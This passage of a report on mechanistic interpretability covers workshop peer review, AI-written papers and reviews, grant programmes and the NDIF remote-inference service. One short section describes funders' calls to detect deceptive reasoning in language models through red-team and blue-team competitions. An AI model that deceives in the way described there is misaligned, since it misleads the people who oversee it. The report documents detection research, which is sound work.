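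Neither the vision workshop nor the actionable interpretability workshop had a reply stage, so authors had no formal way to correct a reviewer who misread their paper. This applied even to the vision workshop's four-page archival papers, so formal publication doesn't guarantee a more thorough review. For ICML papers on the conference track, the actionable interpretability organisers checked only whether the paper suited the workshop.

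Main conferences don't always let authors reply either. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes complaints from authors who could not respond when an area chair raised an objection that no reviewer had made. The chairs answered that a fair chance to reply would have added weeks to a timetable they could not change.

Rejected papers are much harder to study than accepted ones, because most workshops and conferences reveal a submission's authors and text only if they accept it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is an exception. Under its 2026 rules, it names every submission's authors after the decisions and publishes the reviews, including those of rejected and withdrawn papers. A study of what reviewers demand from mechanistic interpretability papers would do best to start there, since most other venues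 would provide only papers that had satisfied their reviewers.

### From 143 submissions to 801

After the Seoul workshop, its programme chairs, who oversee the reviewing, published submission counts in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026). They reported 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and, seven months later, 801 in 2026.

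When they asked ICML for another workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno said that more than 600 people had attended the NeurIPS edition.

The three submission figures aren't quite comparable because the organisers changed who could submit. In 2024 they turned away papers that a peer-reviewed conference had already accepted. For 2026 the workshop's announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), welcomed papers from the ICML main conference and papers then under review at NeurIPS. Some of the 801 submissions would therefore have been ineligible two years earlier.

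Single-author papers also accounted for more than a quarter of the increase, growing from about 9% of submissions (roughly 13 papers) to 24% (nearly 200). The share of submissions whose first author was also first author on another rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six.

The workshop had room for about 200 posters in the hall in Seoul, or 25% of its 801 submissions. The NeurIPS 2025 main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers, or 24.5%. The similar percentages do not by themselves show that the workshop had become as selective as a leading conference.

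The actual acceptance rate was higher than 25%. The building had room for only 200, so the organisers accepted other papers as virtual posters if area chairs thought them good enough.

Even the correct acceptance rate would be a poor basis for comparing the workshop with the conference. Authors can present a paper at the workshop and still publish it elsewhere, which the NeurIPS proceedings don't allow, so they have more reason to send the workshop unfinished or speculative work. A low acceptance rate could then simply mean that the workshop received many weak papers. Its submissions also included papers that ICML had already accepted and others that NeurIPS was still considering, so the same paper could count as an acceptance at one venue and a rejection at the other.

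For the same reasons, the fall from 65% in 2024 doesn't show that reviewers became stricter.

### Papers and reviews written with AI

Arditi and colleagues suspected that AI tools had caused part of the growth. They had read hundreds of abstracts and, despite specialising in the subject, often couldn't work out what a paper claimed after three attempts. Before review began, they ran automatic checks for abstracts that looked AI-written and for invented references. One of the chairs then read every flagged paper, and they rejected 59 of the 801 without review, all for incomprehensible abstracts or flagrantly fabricated references.

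They then estimated how much of the submitted text was AI-written using Pangram, a commercial program that splits each paper into chunks and scores them separately. Over 90% of spotlight papers, the workshop's highest category, had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. Rejected papers had the most flagged text, and papers with one author or a repeat first author had more than average.

Pangram analyzes only writing style, so it can't detect whether a language model ran the experiments, and it may flag a paper by a careful researcher who asked a chatbot to improve their English. The chairs acknowledge the first limitation and say that writing help is especially valuable to people writing in a second language. Pangram's chief executive let them use the program for free for the study, but they chose the method themselves, following an earlier NeurIPS analysis.

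In 2024, almost all of the reviews appeared to be human-written. In 2026, half had at least one chunk of text flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged throughout.

AI-written reviews gave AI-written papers higher scores than other reviews did. The chairs compared scores within each of 24 heavily AI-written papers that had received both kinds of review, and the AI-written reviews' recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average. Differences in quality between papers can't explain the gap, because the reviews compared were of the same paper. But the sample is small, and the comparison doesn't show whether the reviewers' chatbots gave higher scores to AI prose in particular or to all papers.

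A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may well not check its reproducibility or look for missing limitations, both of which the field's organisers had recently asked reviewers to do.

As a remedy, Arditi and colleagues suggest publishing the names of all authors after review, including those of rejected papers, as ICLR does. Authors might take more care if they knew their names would appear beside a bad paper. The policy could also put off inexperienced but honest authors, who have more to lose from a public rejection than a professor does.

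The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* uses submission quotas instead. A participant in the discussion of the chairs' analysis on the forum LessWrong quotes the rules. Each submission uses up part of every author's annual allowance, and that part is smaller when the paper has more authors. Someone who always writes alone can submit two papers a year, rising to nine for someone who always writes in teams of nine. Active reviewers and editors get double the allowance. The scheme targets the kind of growth in single-author papers seen in Seoul, but it disadvantages independent researchers, who supplied much of MI's early work and often had no team.

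In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), contributors from the University of Delaware, Oxford, MATS and two companies argue that the field has no standard way to audit an experiment. They cite two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. They want the field to develop guidelines through continuous collaborative reviewing, unlike ordinary review, which ends with a single decision.

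### A workshop or a conference?

The organisers of the mechanistic interpretability workshop have to apply each time they want to hold it at ICML or NeurIPS. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) reports that ICML received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 the year before, and had room for 44. This acceptance rate of 18% is lower than the rate for papers at NeurIPS.

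Neu and Paquette, the workshop chairs, made the selection without outside reviewers. They were confident that about 70 of the proposals would make good workshops, and they describe the final choice among them as partly a matter of taste. They sometimes preferred a new group to the organisers of an earlier workshop on the same topic. The MI workshop was accepted in 2026, but other chairs could reject a future proposal, however many people had attended the previous workshop.

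A separate conference would remove that uncertainty. Arditi and colleagues calculate that two more doublings would bring the workshop to about 3,200 submissions, roughly the size of ICLR in 2022. They say it would then operate on the scale of a small conference, but they do not propose creating one. A reader on LessWrong suggested separate venues for AI-assisted safety research so that it would not overload the mainstream ones.

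Size alone is a weak argument for a conference when nobody knows how much of the growth will last. The workshop would have to find enough competent reviewers for several thousand papers, and it was already short of careful ones when it had 801. A new conference would also need time to earn the standing that makes an ICML or NeurIPS paper useful to a student looking for a job, and interpretability researchers can already get that credit at the existing conferences. For example, a paper on a fast interpretability method by Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak of Heidelberg was a spotlight at ICML 2026, which placed it in the top 2.2% of 23,918 submissions, according to Heidelberg University's *ICML 2026* (2026) announcement. A separate conference would also cut MI researchers off again from the NLP researchers they had only recently begun to meet.

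Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long computer science seminars, has scheduled a smaller event, *Mechanistic Interpretation of Generative AI Models*, for 24 to 29 October 2027. The four organisers come from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Tübingen, Brown and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, and none of them helped organise the 2024 ICML workshop. The centre lists the seminar under information retrieval (the study of search systems) as well as language and AI.

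## Public and philanthropic grants

Academics who study neural networks use research grants to pay students and postdoctoral researchers and buy computing time. Some of that money comes from ordinary science funding, as it did for the 2021 study of subject-verb agreement. Fellowships that are not specifically for interpretability can also support it. Amil Dravid, a Berkeley doctoral student who helped organise the 2025 vision workshop, held a US Department of Energy fellowship in computational science, according to the organisers' appeal on Manifund.

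The larger programmes that invite interpretability research by description are mostly about AI safety. Several of them mix public and private money.

### Public programmes with private backers

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and two philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, offered $20 million over two years for research on making AI systems demonstrably safe. NSF wrote in the call, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), that safety might "in some instances" require new ways to reverse-engineer and interpret the internal logic of trained models, to find behaviour that outside testing would miss. This is close to a definition of MI, although NSF's summary of the programme didn't use the term.

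Very little of the programme's $20 million can safely be counted as money for MI, because the programme was mainly concerned with other topics. A report by Alur and four co-authors (2025) on an NSF workshop describes autonomous systems for control and robotics as the programme's catalyst. NSF later announced awards of $10.9 million. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, these went to 11 projects. Two of the three projects it described used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

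One NSF award, number 2430539, directly concerns interpretability. It supports Weng, a researcher at UC San Diego who wants to develop explanations of neural networks that people can understand and that work on large models. In UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy*, she says the grant also lets her mentor students interested in AI safety. NSF has also given $9 million to NDIF, the remote-experiment service that Bau directs.

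In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund began with £15 million from a coalition that included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

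More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 101 reached the second stage and 60 won awards, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The announcement describes three winners in detail, and none is a typical mechanistic interpretability project. One is a system that should be safer by design because its parts communicate in ordinary language. Another is about the training process. The third applies mechanism design, an economics term for designing rules and incentives, not mechanisms inside a network.

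The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included interpretability among its priorities, but it was a statement of policy and awarded no grants. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* notes that Britain announced its fund a week later. The fund was almost certainly not a response to the plan, since a week is too short to assemble a coalition of governments, companies and charities.

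### Philanthropic calls

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, said in its *Request for Proposals* (2025) that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. It grouped seven of its 21 research areas under "model transparency", including finding features, building benchmarks for interpretability and using probes to monitor a model while it runs. Only one of the seven, practical applications of methods that use a model's internals, was among the foundation's favourites.

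Open Philanthropy offered start-up funding for new academic laboratories, including to people still looking for a faculty job. This could help the field last, because professors usually stay in their jobs after the start-up funding runs out.

Schmidt Sciences set up a separate programme for interpretability. Its *AI Interpretability* described a competition to detect deceptive reasoning in language models. Red teams would compete against blue teams, who would have to find deceptive behaviour without knowing in advance what it was. Schmidt Sciences then invited proposals for a pilot programme, with a deadline in May 2026, and said that signs of progress might lead to a much larger investment. The invitation reached universities and, through the Alignment Forum, the online community where much of MI began.

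Much smaller sums go through Manifund, a website where donors can support individual proposals. Neel Nanda suggested that the vision workshop's organisers apply there. He wrote that he cared about "a thriving academic field" and that workshops at top conferences were a good way to introduce junior researchers to senior ones. The workshop would have gone ahead without his money, which he offered for extras such as dinners for speakers and organisers. One of the organisers thought a social dinner was important.

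In a larger request on Manifund, *Building Interpretable Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a researcher asks for 12 months of support for a postdoctoral position at MIT to test whether mechanisms found inside existing models can help build more interpretable ones. Donors get their money back if the project doesn't reach its minimum funding goal. The applicant cites an ICLR 2026 paper as a first step, so a conference publication can help raise money even outside the formal grant system.

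### Speed, length and conditions

The four large calls differed in what they offered and to whom:

| | NSF, 2023 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | UK AISI, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant size | Up to $1.5 million | Usually $50,000 to $5 million | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | $300,000 to $1 million |
| Recommended or maximum length | 3 or 4 years, depending on size | Usually 6 months to 2 years for a single project | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if UK AISI paid directly | 1 to 3 years |
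| Applicants | US universities and non-profits | Academics, research organisations and new groups | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide | Universities, national laboratories and non-profits worldwide |
| First written step | Full proposal, with a project description of up to 15 pages | 300-word outline | Form with a problem statement of up to 500 words | Proposal with budget and timeline |

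Open Philanthropy aimed to answer each outline within two weeks and decide roughly two months after receiving a full proposal. UK AISI, though a public funder, planned to be about as quick. Its guidance, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, gave 10 September 2025 as the application deadline and 5 to 19 November as the period when applicants would hear the final decision. These were targets, and neither funder's document shows how long applicants actually waited. NSF asked for much more at the start and had no short preliminary stage.

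Fast grants can be difficult for universities to staff. UK AISI wanted projects to begin within two weeks of a signed agreement, and one applicant objected that this left no time to recruit researchers. Another asked whether to budget for postdoctoral researchers at all. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes both questions and recommends that projects funded directly by UK AISI last four to six months. A laboratory with several postdocs could reassign one, but a new professor with no staff might spend most of a six-month project hiring. A four-year NSF grant could support a student through most of a doctorate.

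UK AISI's payment terms also favoured institutions with cash reserves. It paid monthly in arrears, after grantees had reported on agreed milestones, and considered paying in advance only in exceptional cases. At the end of a grant, it checked a final report against the promised outcomes. Schmidt Sciences also requires interim and final reports, but says its meetings with grantees are not evaluations.

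Schmidt Sciences limits indirect costs, which universities charge for buildings and administration, to 10%. NSF set no special limit on them in its 2023 call. More of a Schmidt grant therefore goes directly to research, but the university may have to cover some indirect costs from other funds.

UK AISI asked applicants for their five most relevant research outputs and accepted preprints and products as well as published papers. Someone from the MI community who had good software but no conference papers could therefore apply, provided a suitable organisation backed them.

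None of the four funders had committed to regular rounds. NSF set two deadlines and has since archived the call. Open Philanthropy described its call as partly an experiment to measure demand, and the Schmidt programme is a pilot. When UK AISI announced its 60 awards, it said that the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, however, it was saying on the website of *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Regular funding is one sign of an institutionalized field. On this evidence, MI researchers have been offered large sums, but with little assurance that similar funding will follow.

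### What a proposal has to promise

Suppose a doctoral student has invented a way to train SAEs to reconstruct a model's activations with less error. The four funders would view this work very differently from one another.

NSF required applicants to have a plan for the safety of a complete system. Each proposal had to state a precise notion of safety, list the conditions under which it held and explain how to validate it. NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked the required sections. It also excluded work that improved safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard measures. This rule would probably have excluded a proposal that offered only a better sparse autoencoder.

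In *Interpretability*, a list of research questions for applicants, UK AISI asks for ways to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at a fraction of the cost while getting similar value, and for solutions to known faults in SAEs. It also suggests testing features and circuits in models that play chess at a superhuman level, which may use concepts that no person has.

Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), its guide to the research areas, calls sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a significant breakthrough but lists several problems with them, including errors that seem important and persistent. Open Philanthropy asked applicants who wanted to find features to identify which weakness they would address. It could fund thoughtful changes to SAEs, but it preferred bigger departures to small changes that raised a score on an established measure. This is unusual pressure from a funder, because small improvements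 on a known benchmark are often the easiest results to publish.

Schmidt Sciences won't support research on training objectives for sparse autoencoders, for example, without evidence that the work helps to monitor or steer a model. The monitoring or steering must also concern deception.

Both philanthropic funders want interpretability methods to be measured against simpler ones. A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs, while a white-box method also uses its weights or activations. If asking a model to avoid biased answers works as well as adjusting its SAE features, interpretability isn't needed for that purpose. Open Philanthropy cites such a result by Durmus and colleagues, in which steering with SAE features did no better than careful prompting. Proposals in its favourite transparency area had to compare the strongest black-box and white-box methods. Schmidt Sciences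 says it wants tools that outperform baselines that have no access to weights.

A project can meet these conditions even if its white-box method doesn't always outperform the alternatives. Open Philanthropy expected current techniques to fail at many of its suggested tasks and was willing to fund research into why. Schmidt Sciences welcomes some negative results, such as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently beats steering methods based on interpretability.

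Open Philanthropy also recommended controls for probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property from the activations even if the model never represents that property. The researcher therefore trains the same probe on shuffled labels, and again on activations from a suitably randomised model. If the probe does nearly as well in either control, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the original model represents. The shuffled-label control comes from Hewitt and Liang, whose method Open Philanthropy cites.

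The questions about deception are harder to answer. Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. By that definition, researchers need to know what a model represents before they can be sure it is deceiving anyone, but that is what the new methods are supposed to find out. UK AISI raises a similar difficulty, asking whether researchers looking for a model's own belief might instead find its representation of what the user believes. If a user wrongly thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model politely agrees, a probe that responds to "Sydney" might have detected the model's representation of the user's belief.

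That is a basic science question, even though UK AISI asks it in order to build lie detectors. Open Philanthropy came closest to funding basic science openly. It had an area for toy models, which are very small networks built to study one puzzling phenomenon at a time. But it too hoped the results would eventually help to control advanced AI, and it told applicants it might ask them to connect their proposals to that aim.

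The Schmidt pilot is much narrower than the Open Philanthropy call of a year earlier. But in the same months Schmidt Sciences ran a second call, for the science of trustworthy AI, with a wider scope and grants of up to $5 million. The pilot's narrow scope therefore doesn't establish that funders are turning away from basic research.

### Why the totals don't add up

Grant funding for mechanistic interpretability is hard to total. Together, NSF's $20 million, Open Philanthropy's $40 million and the Alignment Project's £27 million also cover robots, economics and a great deal of other safety research. Seven of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas came under model transparency, but the foundation didn't promise them a third of the money. Counting only grants with "interpretability" in the title would leave out fellowships like Dravid's and general grants that pay for a student who happens to study circuits.

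The same money can also be counted twice, because funders share programmes. Open Philanthropy was a partner in the NSF programme, and Schmidt Sciences helped pay for the Alignment Project while running its own calls. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its projects had won funding from a research programme run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The announcement also presents them as part of the British Alignment Project, so adding the two programmes together would count those grants twice.

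Published figures also refer to different stages of funding. NSF planned to spend $20 million and announced $10.9 million in awards. UK AISI first described £27 million as the funding available and later as the amount awarded. The Alignment Project and Schmidt Sciences also offer computing resources, which are not counted as cash. A reliable total would require adding up individual awards and estimating how much of each one pays for work on a model's internals.

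## The National Deep Inference Fabric and remote access to large open models

Most university laboratories can't run the largest open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Bau directs, keeps such models loaded on a shared supercomputer and lets researchers read and change the models' activations over the internet. "Inference" means running a trained model.

### Eleven GPUs for one model

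Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter they occupy

405,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes.

The best graphics processors (GPUs) in a well-equipped laboratory typically have about 80 gigabytes of memory each. Llama's weights alone need eleven of them, and the activations need more memory. Since a server usually has eight GPUs, the researcher has to split the model across two servers and adapt the experiment to the split. By comparison, Pythia-1B, the model from the 2026 agreement study, takes up only about 2 gigabytes. Storing Llama at one byte per parameter would halve the memory, but it would still need six GPUs, and the rounding slightly changes the model.

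Companies sell access to their models through text APIs. This avoids the memory problem because the company runs the model, but users can only send and receive text. They cannot save an activation from one run or put it into another.

### How far research lags behind

In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, who built NDIF, tried to measure how much smaller the models researchers study are than the ones available. They took the 411 references in a survey of interpretability research, kept the 184 papers from 2019 onwards that reported experiments on open-weight transformers, and noted the largest model in each. In 2019 and 2020, the median openly released language model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

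They also compared scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%, although much better open-weight models were available.

Memory limits can't fully explain why researchers use small models. According to the paper, laboratories with high-end GPUs can already study models of up to 70 billion parameters, so most of them could have used something better than a model that scores under 40%. Some researchers choose a small model because it is easier to explain, or because others have already mapped a circuit in it, as with GPT-2 small. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues claim only that engineering barriers may be part of the cause. Their sample also comes from a single survey's reference list, and the size ratio rises whenever companies release more giant models, even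 if researchers don't change how they work.

### One experiment, from laptop to server

Researchers write NDIF experiments with NNsight, a free Python library built on PyTorch, the standard toolkit for neural networks. This simplified version of an example by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patches one activation:

```
model = LanguageModel("Llama-3.1-8B")
A = "The Colosseum is located in the city of"
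B = "The Louvre is located in the city of"

with model.trace([A, B], remote=True):
    h = model.layers[5].output
    h[B, "Louvre"] = h[A, "Colosseum"]   # the patch
    answer = model.output[B].save()      # the value to send back
```

Without the patch, the model completes the sentence about the Louvre with "Paris". With it, the answer is "Rome". The experiment goes through five stages:

1. **Writing.** The laptop downloads a skeleton of the model, with the shape of every layer but none of the weights. NNsight records the lines inside the `with` block and does not run them yet. It can use the skeleton to check for mistakes, such as a patch of the wrong size.
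2. **Building the graph.** At the end of the block, NNsight has turned the recorded lines into a graph, a list of operations with arrows showing which results each one needs.
3. **Sending.** `remote=True` sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, and it joins the queue for that model. Without `remote=True`, the same code runs on the researcher's own machine.
4. **Running.** The model is already in memory. NDIF runs both sentences through it and carries out the swap when the calculation reaches layer 5. If the model is split across several GPUs, NDIF first assembles the complete activation and divides it up again after the swap.
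5. **Returning.** Only the values marked `save` go back to the laptop. NDIF deletes each of the others as soon as no remaining operation needs it.

Formally, the model is a graph C = (V, A, E), where V is the set of values, A the set of operations and E the arrows between them. The researcher's code is a second graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Arrows called getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry the model's values to the researcher's operations, and arrows called setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry the results back into the model. The combined graph can't contain a loop. For example, a researcher can't overwrite layer 5 with a value from layer 10 of the same run, because layer 10's value depends on layer 5's. That experiment needs two runs, which NNsight can send as a single request.

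Newer versions of NNsight run the researcher's code directly, pausing it whenever it needs an activation the model has not yet computed. Researchers still write experiments in much the same way.

### Many users, one copy

NNsight attaches a researcher's operations to the model only during a run, because if the Louvre patch stayed in place, the next person to ask about Paris might also get Rome. Anyone who wants to change weights works on a copy. Users also need permission from the organisation that released the model, which NDIF checks through Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

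Anthropic has an internal system called Garçon with a similar purpose. It lets researchers run any code on a model, so users can't safely share one copy and each needs their own. At 810 gigabytes a copy, that would be very expensive for a public service.

NDIF also computes gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an activation changed slightly. It can train small additions to a model while the original weights stay fixed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give code for training a linear probe and a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices that adjust the output of one layer. Retraining all of Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, would take another 810 gigabytes to store one gradient per parameter, plus the memory that the training algorithm itself needs.

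NDIF runs the requests for each model one after another. In a test with Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, between 1 and 100 simulated users asked for the output of a random layer on prompts of up to 24 word pieces. The median wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waits became less predictable. These requests needed very little computation. An hour-long training job would delay everyone behind it for much longer, and the test doesn't show how well NDIF would handle that. The developers planned to let several users share a single run.

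### Speed tests

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a cluster machine with four 80-gigabyte-class GPUs. They patched activations in a batch of 32 examples from the Mary-and-John task and repeated each measurement 128 times. These are the average times in seconds:

| Model | Cluster: load model | Cluster: patch | NDIF: set up | NDIF: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
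| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves time only because the model is already loaded. Patching took longer on NDIF for every model, because the request and the results have to cross the network. With Llama 3.1 70B, using NDIF saves a researcher who has the GPUs about 43 seconds of loading but adds 0.38 seconds to each batch, so the researcher's own GPUs are faster overall after a little over 110 batches. With the 8B model, they are faster after nine.

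So NDIF saves time on short experiments, but researchers with a suitable cluster would do better to run long ones there. Such a cluster can handle the largest model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters. But for a laboratory that can't load the 405B model, the alternative to NDIF is not doing the experiment.

NNsight and three other libraries each took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds to patch Llama 3.1 8B on the cluster. NDIF was about as fast as Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, when both ran a model without patching. NDIF was much faster for patching because Petals has to send activations to the user's machine for editing and then back.

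### The award and the service

In 2024, NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF. The grant's entry in HigherGov's database of government awards, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, lists its dates as 1 May 2024 to 30 April 2028. NSF commits the money in stages, starting with $1,609,400 and reaching a total of $6,191,643 by August 2025, which left about $2.8 million of the announced sum uncommitted.

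The project consists of a computing service, software and a national training programme. Northeastern writes the software, and the computers are at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. In *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, NCSA said its new DeltaAI cluster would host the service, but NDIF now lists GPUs on Delta, another NCSA system. The Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of 63 universities and colleges, is the partner for training and for work with other disciplines.

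NDIF, which is free, opened more widely after a pilot in which early testers tried Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and some DeepSeek-R1 models. The home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator. Users can ask the service to load other models, including saved copies from different stages of training, which researchers need to study how a circuit develops.

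NDIF also claims more than 100 universities and laboratories and more than 1,000 research citations on its home page, but doesn't explain how it counted them. NNsight works without NDIF, so a paper that cites NNsight may describe experiments on a small model on the researcher's own GPU. To find out whether the service has narrowed the size gap, someone would have to repeat the 184-paper survey on newer papers and check which experiments ran remotely.

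### NNterp and Workbench

Model developers give the same parts different names. The layers are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.layers` in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. TransformerLens, a popular library from the MI community, avoids this by rebuilding each model in a common format. But someone has to write every conversion by hand, and the rebuilt model may give slightly different numbers from the original.

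Dumas (2025) describes nnterp as a thin layer over NNsight that works with more than 50 model variants. It keeps the original model and renames its parts. It also includes ready-made versions of common methods, such as adding a vector to a layer's activations to steer the model.

NNterp also tests each model as it loads. It checks that outputs have the right shape, that interventions have an effect and that each word's attention weights sum to 1. Hugging Face changed the format in which Llama and Qwen layers return their activations. Old code that took the first item of a layer's output had been getting the activations for every sentence in a batch, but after the change it could get only those for the first sentence, with no error message. Dumas reports that the change caused bugs in many interpretability experiments and that NNterp's tests caught it on the first day. He describes the tests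 as sanity checks, which can miss subtler bugs. In late 2025 he was still exploring how to make NNterp work with NDIF's remote models.

*NDIF*, a conference abstract by the NDIF team, presents NNsight, NNterp and Workbench as the project's three core tools. It compares NNsight's interventions to experiments in which neuroscientists damage part of a brain or switch neurons on with light.

Workbench is a website for people who want to explore models without writing code. NDIF opened it as a public beta in October 2025 and advertised it as a way to explore a model with 405 billion parameters from a browser. The team also intends it for teaching. Its experiments run on NDIF, so classes that use it depend on NDIF staying open.

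### Other ways to study a large model

| Route | Who runs the model? | Access to activations | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial text API | The company | None | Only text goes in and out |
| Downloaded weights, own GPUs | The laboratory | Full | Buying and maintaining the machines |
| Downloaded weights, rented GPUs | The laboratory | Full | Paying for idle time |
| Public supercomputer | The laboratory | Full | Applying for time, then setting up the model |
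| NDIF | NDIF | Full, for hosted models | Queues, eligibility and choice of models |

Downloading the weights gives a researcher the most control. Nobody else can replace the model halfway through a project, and there is no queue. Renting GPUs avoids having to buy them, but the researcher pays even when they are idle. If each GPU cost $3 an hour, two eight-GPU servers would cost $1,152 a day. NDIF's users share one loaded copy of the model, so a researcher doesn't tie up sixteen GPUs while studying the results of a few short experiments.

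Governments also offer time on supercomputers. The US began piloting the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2024. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that NAIRR has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students with computing, data and software from government and industry. According to OpenMined's *Two Years In*, Britain opened a similar service in July 2025, and the EU has selected 19 sites for its AI Factories, part of its public supercomputing programme.

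A grant of supercomputer time usually provides only machines, so the researcher still has to load the model and make it work across them. That suits someone who wants to train a model or run one experiment for a week. The two kinds of service can be combined, since NDIF uses NAIRR resources.

In May 2026, Argonne National Laboratory opened a service that is closer to NDIF in form. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that it gives researchers access to models from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such a service saves scientists from having to load a model themselves, but it helps with MI only if it also exposes the activations.

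### Between closed and open models

Bau (2024), who directs NDIF, sees the service as more than a way to save money. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* argues that both usual ways of releasing a model are flawed. If a company keeps the weights secret, independent researchers can't examine how the model works, and society may be unprepared when something goes wrong. If the company publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Bau gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people used to make sexual abuse images of children after its developer released the weights.

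He proposes that a trusted host run the model and give researchers access to its internals without giving them the weights. A company could then allow outside audits of a secret model. To stop users from reconstructing the weights, the host would limit how much data they could download. If all users together could download 5 gigabytes a day, copying an 810-gigabyte model would take 162 days, long enough for a careful host to notice. The limit would hardly affect patching experiments, which return only a few numbers.

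A limit like that would hinder other kinds of research, such as training SAEs. One activation in Llama 3.1 405B contains 16,384 numbers, so the activations from a single layer take up about 33 gigabytes per million word pieces, and researchers usually train SAEs on far more text than that. They would have to do the training on the host's machines, where they would again face queues.

Bau also suggests that a host could quickly update a model when someone discovers a danger. This could conflict with reproducibility, another of NDIF's aims, unless the host kept the old version available for checking published results.

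The more basic weakness is that NDIF has so far tested this idea on open-weight models, which people can already download and misuse, so its restrictions on the weights protect very little. Any benefit for closed models depends on companies agreeing to take part, just as NDIF's present catalogue depends on which weights they release. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives no access to models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and encourage companies to adopt it. Bau calls the NSF-funded service a pilot for later commercial or regulatory use.

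The grant ends in April 2028. The code for NNsight and the NDIF server is public, so another institution could set up its own version. It would still need GPUs and people to maintain them, and NDIF currently employs several software engineers. NSF says NAIRR will become a lasting national resource, which could help provide computing power but wouldn't necessarily pay the engineers.

Eligibility is already a problem for researchers outside the United States. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware, but NDIF's *The Fabric* says the NSF-funded computers are for researchers and educators with a US affiliation or collaborator. *Remote Execution*, from the documentation for another tool called lmprobe, describes access as limited to users based in the US, which is stricter than NDIF's wording. Under NDIF's rule, the Technion researchers who write papers with Bau would qualify, but a group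 in Bengaluru with no US collaborators would not, even though it may be just as short of GPUs.

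## Academic reliance on models and tools released by companies

NDIF lets academics run large models, but companies trained most of the models it hosts. Training a strong language model costs far more than a research grant usually covers, so academics mostly study models that others release. OpenAI released GPT-2 and gpt-oss, Meta released Llama, Google released Gemma, and the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen. Two non-profits, EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, released Pythia and OLMo. Since 2024 companies have also given away tools for studying these models, including thousands of trained SAEs.

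### Weights, checkpoints and training data

Companies that release open-weight models usually publish the finished weights but not the training text. The weights are enough for patching, probing or training an SAE. Pythia and OLMo also come with their training text and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

| Question | What a researcher needs | Llama, Gemma, Qwen, gpt-oss | Pythia, OLMo |
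|---|---|---|---|
| Which components produce an answer? | Final weights | Yes | Yes |
| When did a circuit form? | Checkpoints | Usually not | Yes |
| Which training documents mention a fact? | Training text | No | Yes |
| Would the model know the fact without them? | Training text, code and enough GPUs to retrain | No | Small models only |

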